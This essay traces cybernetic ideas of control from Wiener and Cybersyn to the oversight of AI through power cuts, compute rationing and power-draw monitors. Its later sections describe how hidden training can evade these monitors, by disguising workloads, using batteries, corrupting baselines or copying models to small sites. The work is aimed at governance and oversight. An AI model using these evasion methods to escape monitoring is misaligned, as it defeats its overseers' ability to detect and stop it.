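Wiener was much more cautious in *Cybernetics*. Bateson and the anthropologist Margaret Mead had urged him to spend much of his time on social and economic problems. He declined, partly because conditions change too quickly for social statistics to cover a long enough period. Figures from before the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, are of little use for studying the steel industry after it. Social scientists, unlike astronomers, also disturb what they study. An investigation of the stock market, for example, is likely to upset the market.

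Wiener also doubted that large societies regulate themselves, and concluded that the state is "stupider than most of its components". He rejected the common American belief that free competition keeps prices steady, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. He argued that when a game has many players, they form coalitions and then betray them, so a market has no stable state to return to. This goes too far, because the price of wheat usually comes down again after a bad harvest. He thought small communities regulate themselves better because neighbours have to go on living with one another. In large ones, a few wealthy people own the newspapers and radio stations, and he thought this did more than anything else to prevent self-regulation.

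Wiener believed that messages hold a society together but doubted that anyone could measure them well. These beliefs are consistent, though his doubts left the first without a test.

### Government as steering

The political scientist Karl Deutsch developed the thesis in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He proposed looking at government less as a matter of power and more as a matter of steering, which depends on communication. He borrowed four terms from the engineering of guns that follow moving targets:

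- Load is how much change the government has to deal with, and how fast.
- Lag is the time between receiving news and responding to it.
- Gain is the size of the response.
- Lead is how far ahead the government can predict.

A government that learns of a grain shortage three months late and then doubles its imports may produce a glut. If it then cuts imports just as sharply, the shortage may return. The lag and gain of its response are too large, so the grain supply oscillates like the speed of a steam engine with a badly adjusted governor.

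Deutsch also described power as the ability to do without learning. A strong government can ignore bad news and make other people adapt. This definition brings material resources back into his account, because a government can ignore news of a famine only if it has enough soldiers or grain to survive the consequences.

According to *Control Information Theory*, social scientists have made little rigorous use of cybernetics, despite Deutsch's efforts, for lack of a measure of what information does. A simpler difficulty is that the people in a country disagree about what the target should be, so there is no single error to measure, as there is with a gun, whose error can be given in degrees.

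In *Societies* (1966), the sociologist Talcott Parsons divided human action into four levels, from top to bottom: culture, the social system, the personality and the body. Culture has the most information and the least energy, and the body has the reverse. Parsons held that systems high in information but low in energy control those high in energy but low in information. In a washing machine, for example, a timer that needs very little electricity controls the motor and the water heater. A speed limit likewise takes almost no energy to write down, but it affects how much fuel thousands of cars burn.

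Energy still matters in this scheme because the lower levels limit what the higher ones can do. A country can't keep its courts and schools running if its people are starving. Within those limits, the higher levels determine what the society does.

A system needs more than information to control another, though. A washing machine's timer can start a motor because someone has connected it to a switch, while a library, which holds far more information, can't. Parsons's ranking therefore needs an amplifier between each level and the next, which in a society means people willing to carry out the law. The ranking also rests on analogy rather than measurement, because no one has counted the bits in a culture.

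### Energy as the basis of social power

In *Environment, Power, and Society* (1971), the ecologist Howard T. Odum started with energy, drawing forests, farms and cities as circuits in which it flows from a source through stores and users and ends up as waste heat. Modern farming shows why he thought this was necessary. Tractors burn diesel and factories use fossil fuel to make fertiliser, so, as Odum put it, the potatoes people eat are partly made of oil. This fuel is part of the reason harvests have grown, and anyone who leaves it out will credit the whole increase to the farmer's knowledge.

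Odum later tried to include information in the same accounts. He added up all the energy that goes directly or indirectly into making something and called the total its emergy (with an m). An engineer's knowledge has high emergy. At 10 million joules a day, her food alone comes to about 70 billion joules over twenty years of growing up and studying. Emergy doesn't measure how good the information is, because surveying and printing a wrong map can take as much energy as producing a right one.

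In *Energy and Structure* (1975), the anthropologist Richard Newbold Adams used energy to define power. He distinguished control, which people have over things, from power, which they have over other people. Social power comes from controlling flows of energy or materials that others care about. A landowner who controls an irrigation gate has power over the farmers downstream. They can choose whether to obey him, but they know he can shut off their water.

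This explains why anyone obeys, which Parsons leaves out. But the threat in Adams's example of power, like most threats, also depends on information. The farmers have to know about the gate, and the landowner has to find out whether they have obeyed. If the threat works, the gate stays open and the flow of water doesn't change, so measuring the flow would show no sign of the landowner's power.

### Why faster machines needed more control

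The sociologist James Beniger connected the two approaches in *The Control Revolution* (1986). He argued that steam power caused a "crisis of control" in the nineteenth-century United States, because factories and railways moved materials faster than people could keep track of them. After a fatal head-on collision in 1841, the Western Railroad in Massachusetts reorganised its management, defining duties clearly and requiring regular reports.

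The faster vehicles travel towards each other on a single track, the less time there is to warn them. Two wagons 10 kilometres apart, each travelling at 5 kilometres an hour, meet after an hour, so a rider going at 15 kilometres an hour has plenty of time to warn one of them. Two trains the same distance apart, each travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, meet after ten minutes, when the rider has covered only 2.5 kilometres. The railway then needs either a faster signal, such as the telegraph, or a timetable that keeps the trains apart.

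Beniger traced the growth of bureaucracy, advertising and data processing to the same pressure. He also pointed out that an organisation can improve its control by reducing the information it has to process. In 1883, American railways replaced dozens of local times with a few standard time zones, which left dispatchers with fewer time differences to allow for. The tortoise's shell in Ashby's example similarly leaves the animal with fewer blows to respond to.

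He explains convincingly why businesses wanted better control, but better control also increased energy use. Telegraphs let railways run more trains on the same track, and those trains burned more coal. Over the century, energy use and information processing each allowed the other to grow.

### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and set out to build socialism by democratic means. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, Corfo, asked the British cybernetician Stafford Beer for help. The historian Eden Medina describes the result in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

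The system had four parts. A telex network, built largely from 400 machines the team found in storage, let factories send typed messages to Corfo over ordinary communication lines. Software called Cyberstride, running on one mainframe, checked the factories' production figures for unusual changes. An economic simulator was meant to test policies. An operations room, with seven chairs facing screens, was meant to bring the information together for decisions.

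Beer relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety. No central office could have a response ready for every problem in every factory, so he wanted factories to solve most problems themselves. If one of a factory's five or so key indicators went outside its normal range, Cyberstride was to warn that factory's manager. Higher officials would hear about the problem only if the manager hadn't fixed it within an agreed time.

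In practice, headquarters heard immediately, though two accounts disagree about whether the factory did too. In an earlier article, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), Medina reports that the head of the software team remembered sending results straight to Corfo without telling individual managers. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician whose notes on her book are also called *Project Cybersyn* (2022), quotes a passage in which staff alerted the factory, the telex room and the project's director all at once. Both practices removed the delay that had protected the factories' independence, and neither needed new equipment.

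People in the factories had their own priorities too. Medina writes that the team was constantly frustrated in trying to get managers to send figures every day, while owners of private factories asked to join so that they could use the telex for free. The telex network was the only part the government used regularly. The simulator stayed experimental, and designers had to draw the operations room's charts by hand.

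### The truck owners' strike

The strike started in the remote southern province of Aisén, according to *Chile: The Balanced View*, a collection of articles on the period. Most of the strikers owned only one or two trucks and feared that a planned state trucking agency would put them out of business. Shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined them. NZPA-Reuter reported on 2 November 1972, in *Chilean strike not settled*, that the stoppage had begun on 11 October and had disrupted food and fuel supplies for more than three weeks.

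Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for sectors including transport, industry, energy and food supplies. Telex machines and a secret telephone network of 84 numbers connected them. When factories reported that they were running out of fuel, the industrial centre passed the message to others that could spare some. Other messages were about which trucks were available and which roads were clear. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day, across a country more than 5,000 kilometres long.

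A 300-character telex message, at five bits per character, holds at most 1,500 bits, enough to tell a driver where to go and which road to take. Driving a loaded truck 100 kilometres along that road still takes about 30 litres of diesel, or roughly a billion joules.

An energy official at Corfo recalled that the network coordinated 200 loyal trucks to counter a strike by 40,000 truckers. If each striker had just one truck, the government had one truck for every 200 idle ones. Even if better information had doubled the work of the loyal trucks, by cutting out empty return journeys and wasted trips, they would have replaced only 1 per cent of the idle trucks. The network must have helped mainly by showing which loads were most urgent.

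Edwards (2026) estimates in *Networked Information and Industrial Output* that the strike cut Chile's industrial output by about 9 per cent. The drop would probably have been far larger if 200 trucks had been carrying everything, so factories must also have had stocks or other transport.

### What the network achieved

Medina judges that the telex network helped the government survive by letting it react quickly to many of the emergencies the strike caused. She doesn't claim it defeated the strikers. Shalizi, drawing on her book, stresses that the strike ended in a political compromise, in which Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet. He thinks the network gave the government time and a better bargaining position. He also finds no sign that the coordination used Cyberstride, the operations room or any principle of cybernetics, and says telegrams would have worked as well.

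Shalizi is right that the episode is poor evidence for Beer's software. But the reports that went up, the orders that came back down, and the further reports on the results formed a feedback loop, whatever machine carried them. Wiener thought Burgoyne needed this kind of two-way communication.

Edwards provides the only statistical test. He used monthly figures for twenty industrial sectors and a model of how much each depended on trucks to predict how badly the strike should have hurt each one. The four sectors the government had named as priorities did better than predicted, by an average of 17 points on an output index. About one in ten random choices of four sectors would show at least as large an advantage over the rest, so the result could be due to chance.

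The gains also came mostly in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution. Food and drink needed the most coordination, but Edwards finds that priority status gave them no measurable protection. It is therefore difficult to credit the gains to the telex network alone, since the army brought people and transport as well as messages. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) dismisses the whole project as "a masterful branding effort", which seems a fair description of the operations room but not of the telex network.

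In mid-1973 the truck owners struck again, and the government used the same network to find trucks and open roads, with worse results. Firms hadn't rebuilt the stocks they had used up in October, as *Chile: The Balanced View* points out, and opponents of the government attacked the trucks, buses and trains that were still running. By mid-August twenty people had died. The government was probably no less informed than before, but it had fewer goods to move and fewer safe ways to move them. The strike was still going on when the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September.

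### Signal, amplifier and power supply in a state

Chile's government in October 1972 can be compared with the powered gun turret part by part.

| Part | Gun turret | Chile, October 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Voltage that shows the error | Telex reports and orders |
| Amplifier | Circuit that controls the generator's current | Officials and managers who could release fuel and send out trucks |
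| Power supply | Generator | Diesel, and the food that people lived on |
| Actuator | Motor | Trucks and their drivers |

The 200 trucks needed diesel to move, and without the telex they might have gone to the wrong places. The case fits Parsons's hierarchy, because a small flow of messages directed a much larger flow of fuel.

It fails to explain the strike itself. On 11 October the strikers' trucks still worked and the strikers understood what the government wanted, so neither energy nor information had run out. The owners had stopped cooperating, which a turret's motor cannot do. Adams's theory explains this better, because the strikers controlled something everyone else needed and used it to bargain. The government in turn had to offer a settlement that changed what its opponents were willing to do, rather than give them new information.

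In a state, the amplifier is made of people, and its gain depends on whether they obey. If an order passes through four people who each carry it out nine times in ten, it takes effect about two times in three. This assumes that they fail independently, as worn-out parts do, but in a strike people refuse together and choose the moment when refusing will do the most damage.

People can also falsify the signal. A thermostat's sensor may be wrong by accident, but a factory manager who expects a higher target next month has a reason to report less than the factory made. Shalizi notes that such misreporting would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important. Adding telex lines wouldn't have helped, because they would have carried false reports as well as true ones.

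Ashby's game of disturbance and response assumes that disturbances don't depend on the regulator's weaknesses, just as the weather doesn't depend on a heater's settings. But an opponent can learn which responses a government has and choose an action that none of them can counter. The attackers did this in 1973 when they targeted the vehicles, which the government could still locate by telex but couldn't protect that way.

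## Can AI be controlled through its energy supply?

Alan Turing raised the idea of controlling machines through their power supply in a BBC talk on 15 May 1951, which survives as *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture* (Turing, 1951). He supposed that machines might come to think better than people. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought humanity ought to feel humbled. A switch is enough to cut the power, but people would also need information to choose the moment, and Turing didn't say where they would get it.

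### The size of the supply

Data centres, which house computers for AI and other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, and AI accounts for only part of it. The agency projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 and counts 93 purpose-built AI data centres, with a combined capacity of about 17 gigawatts, in September 2026.

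The largest of these sites is probably the one Amazon and the AI company Anthropic have at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the site's computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, as much as half a million of the thermostat's 2,000-watt heaters. Colossus 2 is second, with about 946 megawatts. The order is uncertain, because Epoch AI expects one estimate in five to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. The figures exclude electricity for cooling, and they are for capacity, so the computers may draw less.

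### A chip's energy and kT ln 2

The laws of thermodynamics require almost none of this electricity. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy used by an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip. In large multiplications with 16-bit numbers, it used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arithmetic operation. That is 380 million to 760 million times kT ln 2, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at room temperature.

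The comparison is rough because one operation does not correspond to erasing one bit. But even if every operation had to erase 100 bits, the chip would use millions of times the minimum energy. The A100 dates from 2020, and newer chips perform more operations per joule. A tenfold improvement would reduce the first ratio to tens of millions.

The energy goes into charging and discharging the chip's wires and transistors. It depends on how many of them switch, how much charge they hold, and the square of the voltage. Engineers and programmers can change all of these. On the same A100, an operation took 19.5 picojoules with 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many transistors as possible, and 0.79 picojoules with 8-bit zeros. Changing the number format alone changed the energy by a factor of about 13. The minimum, kT ln 2, was practically the same throughout.

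Chips could therefore do much more computing with the same electricity before reaching physical limits, and engineers can treat an AI system's energy and information separately, as they can for a gun turret.

### Cutting the power

A circuit breaker is either open or closed, so each command to it carries at most 1 bit. At New Carlisle, a 1-bit command could cut off 1,037 megawatts. Opening a breaker doesn't require the AI system to understand or obey anything, unlike sending a shutdown instruction to its software, but it does require people at the site who are willing to open it.

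Ashby's game of disturbance and response can be drawn as a table, with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and an outcome in each cell. Cutting the power is a column with the same outcome in every row, because the computers stop whatever they were doing. The person at the breaker therefore doesn't need to know what has gone wrong, but can't use the breaker to get any outcome other than stopping the computers.

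Suppose an AI system that answers medical questions gives ten times the right dose for one drug. Cutting the power stops that answer along with all the correct ones, and the wrong dose returns when the power does, because the stored model hasn't changed. Correcting the dose might take a message of only a few hundred bits, but they have to be the right bits, which no sequence of power cuts can supply.

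Cutting the grid connection to a data center may not stop its computers if the site has its own power. Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges* quotes the International Energy Agency as saying that developers, held up by slow grid connections, are planning many sites with their own gas-fired generators, although many of these projects are at an early stage. On-site batteries are also becoming important. To be sure of stopping the computers, someone has to control a switch between the chips and all of their power sources.

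### Rationing power and chips

Rationing limits how much computing anyone can do. Most proposals focus on training, when a developer adjusts an AI model's internal settings to fit large amounts of data. Using the finished model is called inference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) summarises the main proposals for regulating AI through computing. Governments could keep registers of AI chips and check where they are. Developers might have to register training runs above a certain size, submit them to an audit, or give them up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement under which countries would monitor, restrict or ban large training runs but allow inference. Another proposal would have firms that rent out computers keep records and enforce the rules. The United States had a limited rule of this kind under Executive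 Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 to January 2025.

At the A100's 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, 10²⁶ operations take between 110 and 219 trillion joules. New Carlisle's computers could draw that much in 30 to 59 hours, though a real run would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. It would therefore be hard to prevent such a run with an annual electricity allowance, because a site with enough electricity to serve its customers all year has enough for many runs of that size.

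Rationing AI chips would hurt other people less than rationing electricity, because hospitals and steelworks also need electricity, while AI chips have few uses outside AI. Shortages already limit the supply of both, but they slow careful developers as well as careless ones. The International Energy Agency says that a lack of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment is slowing the construction of data centres.

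Texas has gone furthest in using the grid to hold back data centres, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A 2025 state law deals with curtailing large users' supply when the grid is under strain. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every project. His reasons, quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), include affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for local communities. According to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026), requests for power totalled 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, while the state's record demand was 91 gigawatts.

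The audit covers each project's finances, owners, electricity, water and effects on its neighbours, but not what the computers will do. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the pause covers cryptocurrency mines and cloud storage as well as AI, but may not cover sites that rely entirely on their own generators. That scope makes sense for protecting the grid, but a rule meant to make AI safer would need to exclude cloud storage and include AI sites that have their own power.

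The Texas pause shows how a government can use control over energy to get information. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the regulator had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms for their power and water figures, and only 28 replied. Under the governor's order, a project that doesn't answer can't connect to the grid. This is power in Adams's sense, like the landowner's control of the irrigation gate, and a government could use it to demand safety reports as well as water figures.

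A limit on electricity restricts computing less as chips and software become more efficient. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the power used per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in energy history, although data centres' total electricity use still rose by 17 per cent in 2025. If the number of operations chips perform per joule doubled every two years, a site with a fixed power supply could do 32 times as much computing after ten years.

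The limit would still slow the growth of computing capacity in the meantime. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about elevenfold growth in two years. If the site's electricity had been fixed and its chips had improved at the rate just assumed, its capacity would only have doubled in two years. Regulators could also lower the limit as chips improved, if they knew how fast chips were improving.

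### Reading the power draw

A third approach leaves the power on and measures it to find out what the computers are doing. Training and inference use electricity in different patterns. In training, the chip runs the model on some data, works backwards to calculate how each setting contributed to the error, and then updates the settings. Inference involves only the first of these stages. The update depends mainly on moving data in and out of memory, so the current dips briefly while it happens.

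Rahman and Tajdari looked for such patterns in the power, temperature and activity readings that NVIDIA chips record once a second. Across nine types of chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it misclassified 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. In the hardest cases, they disguised the training in ways that were new to the classifier, and its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The readings also pass through software that the data centre's operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings unless the hardware prevented it.

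Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip so that they didn't have to rely on the operator's software. They recorded the chip running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, in five-second samples. Their classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that was hardest to detect updated only a small part of the model and filled most of the time with inference. The classifier detected it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule that looked for the dip in the signal.

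A monitor can learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, rather than learn what forbidden work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200. The permitted work was inference and idling, and the hidden training ran in bursts of 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all 188 scored bursts, typically after 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

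One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very few for a single chip, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run ought to cause.

Kimpson's monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out idling, the monitor raises the alarm almost whenever the chip is idle, so inspectors can see that something is wrong. An operator can do more harm by secretly training a model during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold made the monitor miss one kind of disguised training completely. It still caught undisguised training and raised no false alarms, so an inspector who checked only those two things would have thought it was working.

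### A meter at the site's entrance

Few operators would let inspectors attach a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single power meter for a whole site could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle.

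The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and it needed only two meter readings a second.

Varying the amount of computing in each cycle was the only disguise that worked well. In its best form it hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute samples. But a run lasts for days, so evidence accumulates. After one day the method had caught 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. In a test with a small model, the disguise also increased the computing needed to get the same result by 93 per cent, and another version increased it by 267 per cent.

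| Study | Where it measured | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings, nine types | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | 97% accuracy overall | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | Counted in the accuracy |
| Kimpson | Power cable of one chip | Caught in at least 99.9% of samples | At least 99.9% | One in 8.8 hours |
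| Kimpson and colleagues | Whole site, simulated | Caught in at least 96% of samples | 27% of samples, 87% of runs within a day | 1% of samples, 0.1% of runs |

The results for whole sites matter most for an international agreement, but they have the weakest evidence. No one in these studies measured a real data centre from outside, and Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their own model of how inference uses power. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the detector.

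Batteries could make training harder to detect from a site's power use. A battery between the chips and the meter could charge during each lull and discharge during each burst, so that the meter recorded a steady load. The International Energy Agency recommends batteries for AI sites because the sites' demand swings so quickly. An operator could therefore install one to help the grid and also hide its training.

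### How much computing a meter can miss

The classifiers of Kimpson and of Gargiulo and Kulp use only the pattern of the current, not its size, so the power cable serves as a source of information. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues instead considered energy, asking how much hidden computing a site's total electricity use could rule out.

Suppose an operator declares a certain number of operations on 16-bit numbers. Without any cheating, each might take up to 2.19 picojoules, so the inspectors have to accept energy use up to that level. If the operator makes each one take only 1.10 picojoules, the remaining 1.09 picojoules per declared operation are enough for about two hidden operations on 8-bit numbers, at 0.51 picojoules each.

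The operator also needs free time on the chips. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42 per cent of the time and the hidden work takes the other 58 per cent, and the meter would show nothing unusual. Because the A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, the hidden work comes to 1.16 times the most 16-bit work the machine could have done in the whole period.

This is an upper limit, which assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once. Kimpson and colleagues found that with an actual schedule, an operator could hide at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. Inspectors can lower the upper limit to 0.059, but only with much more information, which they could get, for example, by rerunning the declared work under the same conditions.

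An observer can learn a good deal about the kind of work being done from the pattern of the current, but little about the amount of work from the total energy used. Wiener had made a similar point about computers.

Even a perfect classifier would not identify what a model is being trained or used to do. Training a model to predict how proteins fold may show the same pattern of power use as training one to break into computers. A finished system that is doing harm is running inference, which most of these monitors would report as permitted.

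### Copies, delays and dependence

Cutting the power at one site does not stop a copy of the same AI model in another building. A copy is only a file, and running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it. Rahman and Tajdari ran large models such as DeepSeek-V3 on machines with no more than eight AI chips. Such a machine might draw 10 kilowatts, about a hundred-thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity. Epoch AI says it has trouble finding data centres below 100 megawatts, so nobody is likely to find a single machine by its electricity use.

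The usual reply is that small sites can't do everything a large one can. Training the most capable models takes many chips in one place or linked by fast connections, and there are few enough sites of that size to list and inspect. A hundred scattered machines could run only a limited number of copies of a model. This is a good argument for using power cuts to stop training, but it is much weaker once a model has been copied, because one copy may be enough to do harm.

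Harm may also occur before the power is cut. A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, and nearly all the delay comes from detecting a problem and deciding what to do. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so detecting it after a day still leaves time to stop it. But a system in use can send an email or move money in less than a second, and cutting its power afterwards doesn't undo either action.

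Overseers could reduce the delay by making "off" the default. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a licence to run, as a way to enforce export controls. If the licence expired every hour, overseers who were unsure could stop the chips by not renewing it. But they would have to decide every hour, and would need a reason to renew the licence each time.

The decision to cut power is harder if people rely on the system. Many customers may share one data centre, so opening its main breaker could cut off a hospital's records along with the program that caused the alarm. As more services move onto AI systems, a power cut would do more harm, and the threat of one becomes less believable. Chile's truck owners had similar power over their government because the country relied on them.

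Smaller breakers would help. If a site had ten sections with a breaker each, operators could choose among 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits instead of 1, and leave the hospital running. Because all the chips in a large training run wait for the slowest, cutting one section can also stall the run, at least until the operator restarts it without that section. But someone has to know which section to cut. Services can also have a backup, perhaps an older AI system or a procedure staff follow by hand. Backups need practice, and an organisation has to pay for them before anything goes wrong.

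### Choosing the moment

Controlling AI through its power supply depends on identifying Turing's "strategic moments". Suppose an AI system is dangerous on 10 days in every 1,000, and that society loses 1 unit of value by stopping it for a day and 100 by leaving it on during a dangerous day. The overseers have an alarm that correctly identifies 90% of dangerous days and 90% of safe days. The table compares four policies over 1,000 days, assuming that cutting the power always prevents the harm.

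| Policy | Days without power | Dangerous days missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cut | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Always cut | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cut on 108 days at random | 108 | 8.9 | 1,000 |
| Cut when the alarm sounds | 108 | 1 | 208 |

The last two policies use the same breaker equally often and save the same amount of electricity. Cutting at random is no better than doing nothing, but following the alarm reduces the cost by four-fifths, even though the alarm supplies only about 0.025 bits of information a day.

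Eleven of every 12 cuts would still look like mistakes, because the alarm sounds on 99 safe days and 9 dangerous ones. The cuts are worth making given the assumed losses, but overseers who have stopped a popular service 11 times unnecessarily will be under pressure to ignore the twelfth alarm. If a day's stoppage caused a loss of 20 units instead of 1, following the alarm would lead to a total loss of 2,260 units, more than twice the loss from never cutting the power.

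A dangerous answer can take the same amount of electricity as a safe one, so a better alarm would need to draw on what the system writes, what it does and what its operators know about it.

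## Does information limit how far AI can be controlled?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener warned that people may fail to correct a machine even when they have the power to stop it, because a fast machine can do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing. Later writers have used theorems about information to make the stronger claim that nobody can ever fully control advanced AI.

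### Wiener's warning about speed

Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can put out only what people put in, and that people can therefore always correct it. Checkers programs already cast doubt on this, because they could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener accepted that people might in principle understand everything a machine does, but thought they might understand it only long after the machine had finished its task.

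The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would take control of mankind. Wiener thought the machines of Butler's day were much less dangerous because they "involved only power" and did not think or communicate.

Wiener called human action "a feedback action", meaning that people need information about what is happening to act at the right time. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand, because he can't feel what position his body is in. Likewise, the owners of a fast machine may have a working switch but not know when to use it until it is too late. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory programmed for maximum output fills its warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. The owner could have stopped it at any time, but he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

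### Delay and rate

Wiener gave no formula, but his argument implies a limit on delay. Suppose some damage starts at size x₀ and grows by a factor of e^(rt) in time t, and the overseers can repair damage up to size X. The time they take to notice the problem, decide what to do and act must be less than

ln(X/x₀)/r.

For example, a faulty program might corrupt one file and then spread, so that the number of corrupted files keeps doubling. The table shows how long the staff have to respond.

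| Corrupted files double every | Files the staff can restore | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 100 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 | 133 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 second | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 1 second | 1,000,000 | 20 seconds |

Being able to repair more damage gives staff little extra time. If the number of damaged files doubles every second, staff who can restore a thousand times as many files get only about ten more seconds.

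The rate of feedback is less of a problem here. By the data-rate theorem, a controller needs just over 1 bit per second to stabilize a quantity that doubles every second, and people can act on about 10 bits per second. Rate becomes a problem when people have to approve everything a machine does. If an AI system takes 1,000 actions an hour, a reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each can check only 120 of them.

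Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine in time, they had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. This means supplying the information before the machine starts, as a designer does when choosing a heater's settings. He illustrated how hard that is with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

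Slowing the machine down or using a faster controller would also help. A circuit breaker, for example, reacts sooner than any engineer. In his article, Wiener says little about using one machine to correct another, although automatic correction was the subject of his earlier work.

### Yampolskiy's case against full control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further than Wiener. He considered the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concluded that people can't fully control it. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and that people can make advanced AI safer, but he thinks partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake.

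One of his proofs uses the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. This shows that no machine can carry out every order someone can put into words. A thermostat can't keep a room both above and below 20 °C either, but we wouldn't call it out of control, so this limit has little to do with danger.

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields, mostly as quotations, and admits that this forces him to cherry-pick. His examples from control theory include Ashby's law of requisite variety and Touchette and Lloyd's limit, under which each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty. He also cites Roger Conant and Ashby's theorem that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model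 it.

The theorems are sound. They limit how well a regulator can control chosen variables, but they don't require it to understand everything else the system does. Suppose an AI system deals with a company's suppliers and can write more messages than anyone could count. The owner wants to approve every payment above $1,000. Her bank's software reads the amount in each payment order and either lets the payment through or holds it, a decision that takes at most 1 bit per order. The software doesn't need to model why the system ordered the payment. The model that Conant and Ashby's theorem requires can be just as crude. A thermostat's model of a room has two states, "too cold" and "warm enough".

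Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's point that a regulator which learns only from errors can never be perfect, because perfect success would leave it no errors to learn from. This hardly matters when heating a room, since an error of half a degree is enough to correct the heater and too small to bother anyone. It matters much more for a disaster that gives no small warnings first.

His argument is also strong where people can't list or measure the variables that matter. The system that deals with suppliers could obey the payment rule and still leak the company's designs or write software with a hidden flaw. If a monitor gives the same reading for flawed and sound software, that reading carries no information about whether the software is flawed, and no response based on it can help. So the theorems limit control of AI, but how tightly depends on the evidence available about each variable.

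Yampolskiy reasons in a similar way from Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can test every possible program for a property such as safety. AI safety researchers reply that they only need to build one program that they can check. Yampolskiy answers that there is about a 91 per cent chance of having to deal with an AI built without safety in mind. He bases this on a conference where perhaps 100 of over 10,000 participants went to a safety workshop, and on the assumption that safety researchers are ten times as productive as others. Even if the estimate is right, it only predicts what researchers will do and doesn't prove that control is impossible.

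### Machines that watch machines

An overseer with too few responses can use other machines to multiply them. Ashby ended *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with this idea, suggesting that a small regulator could build a larger one.

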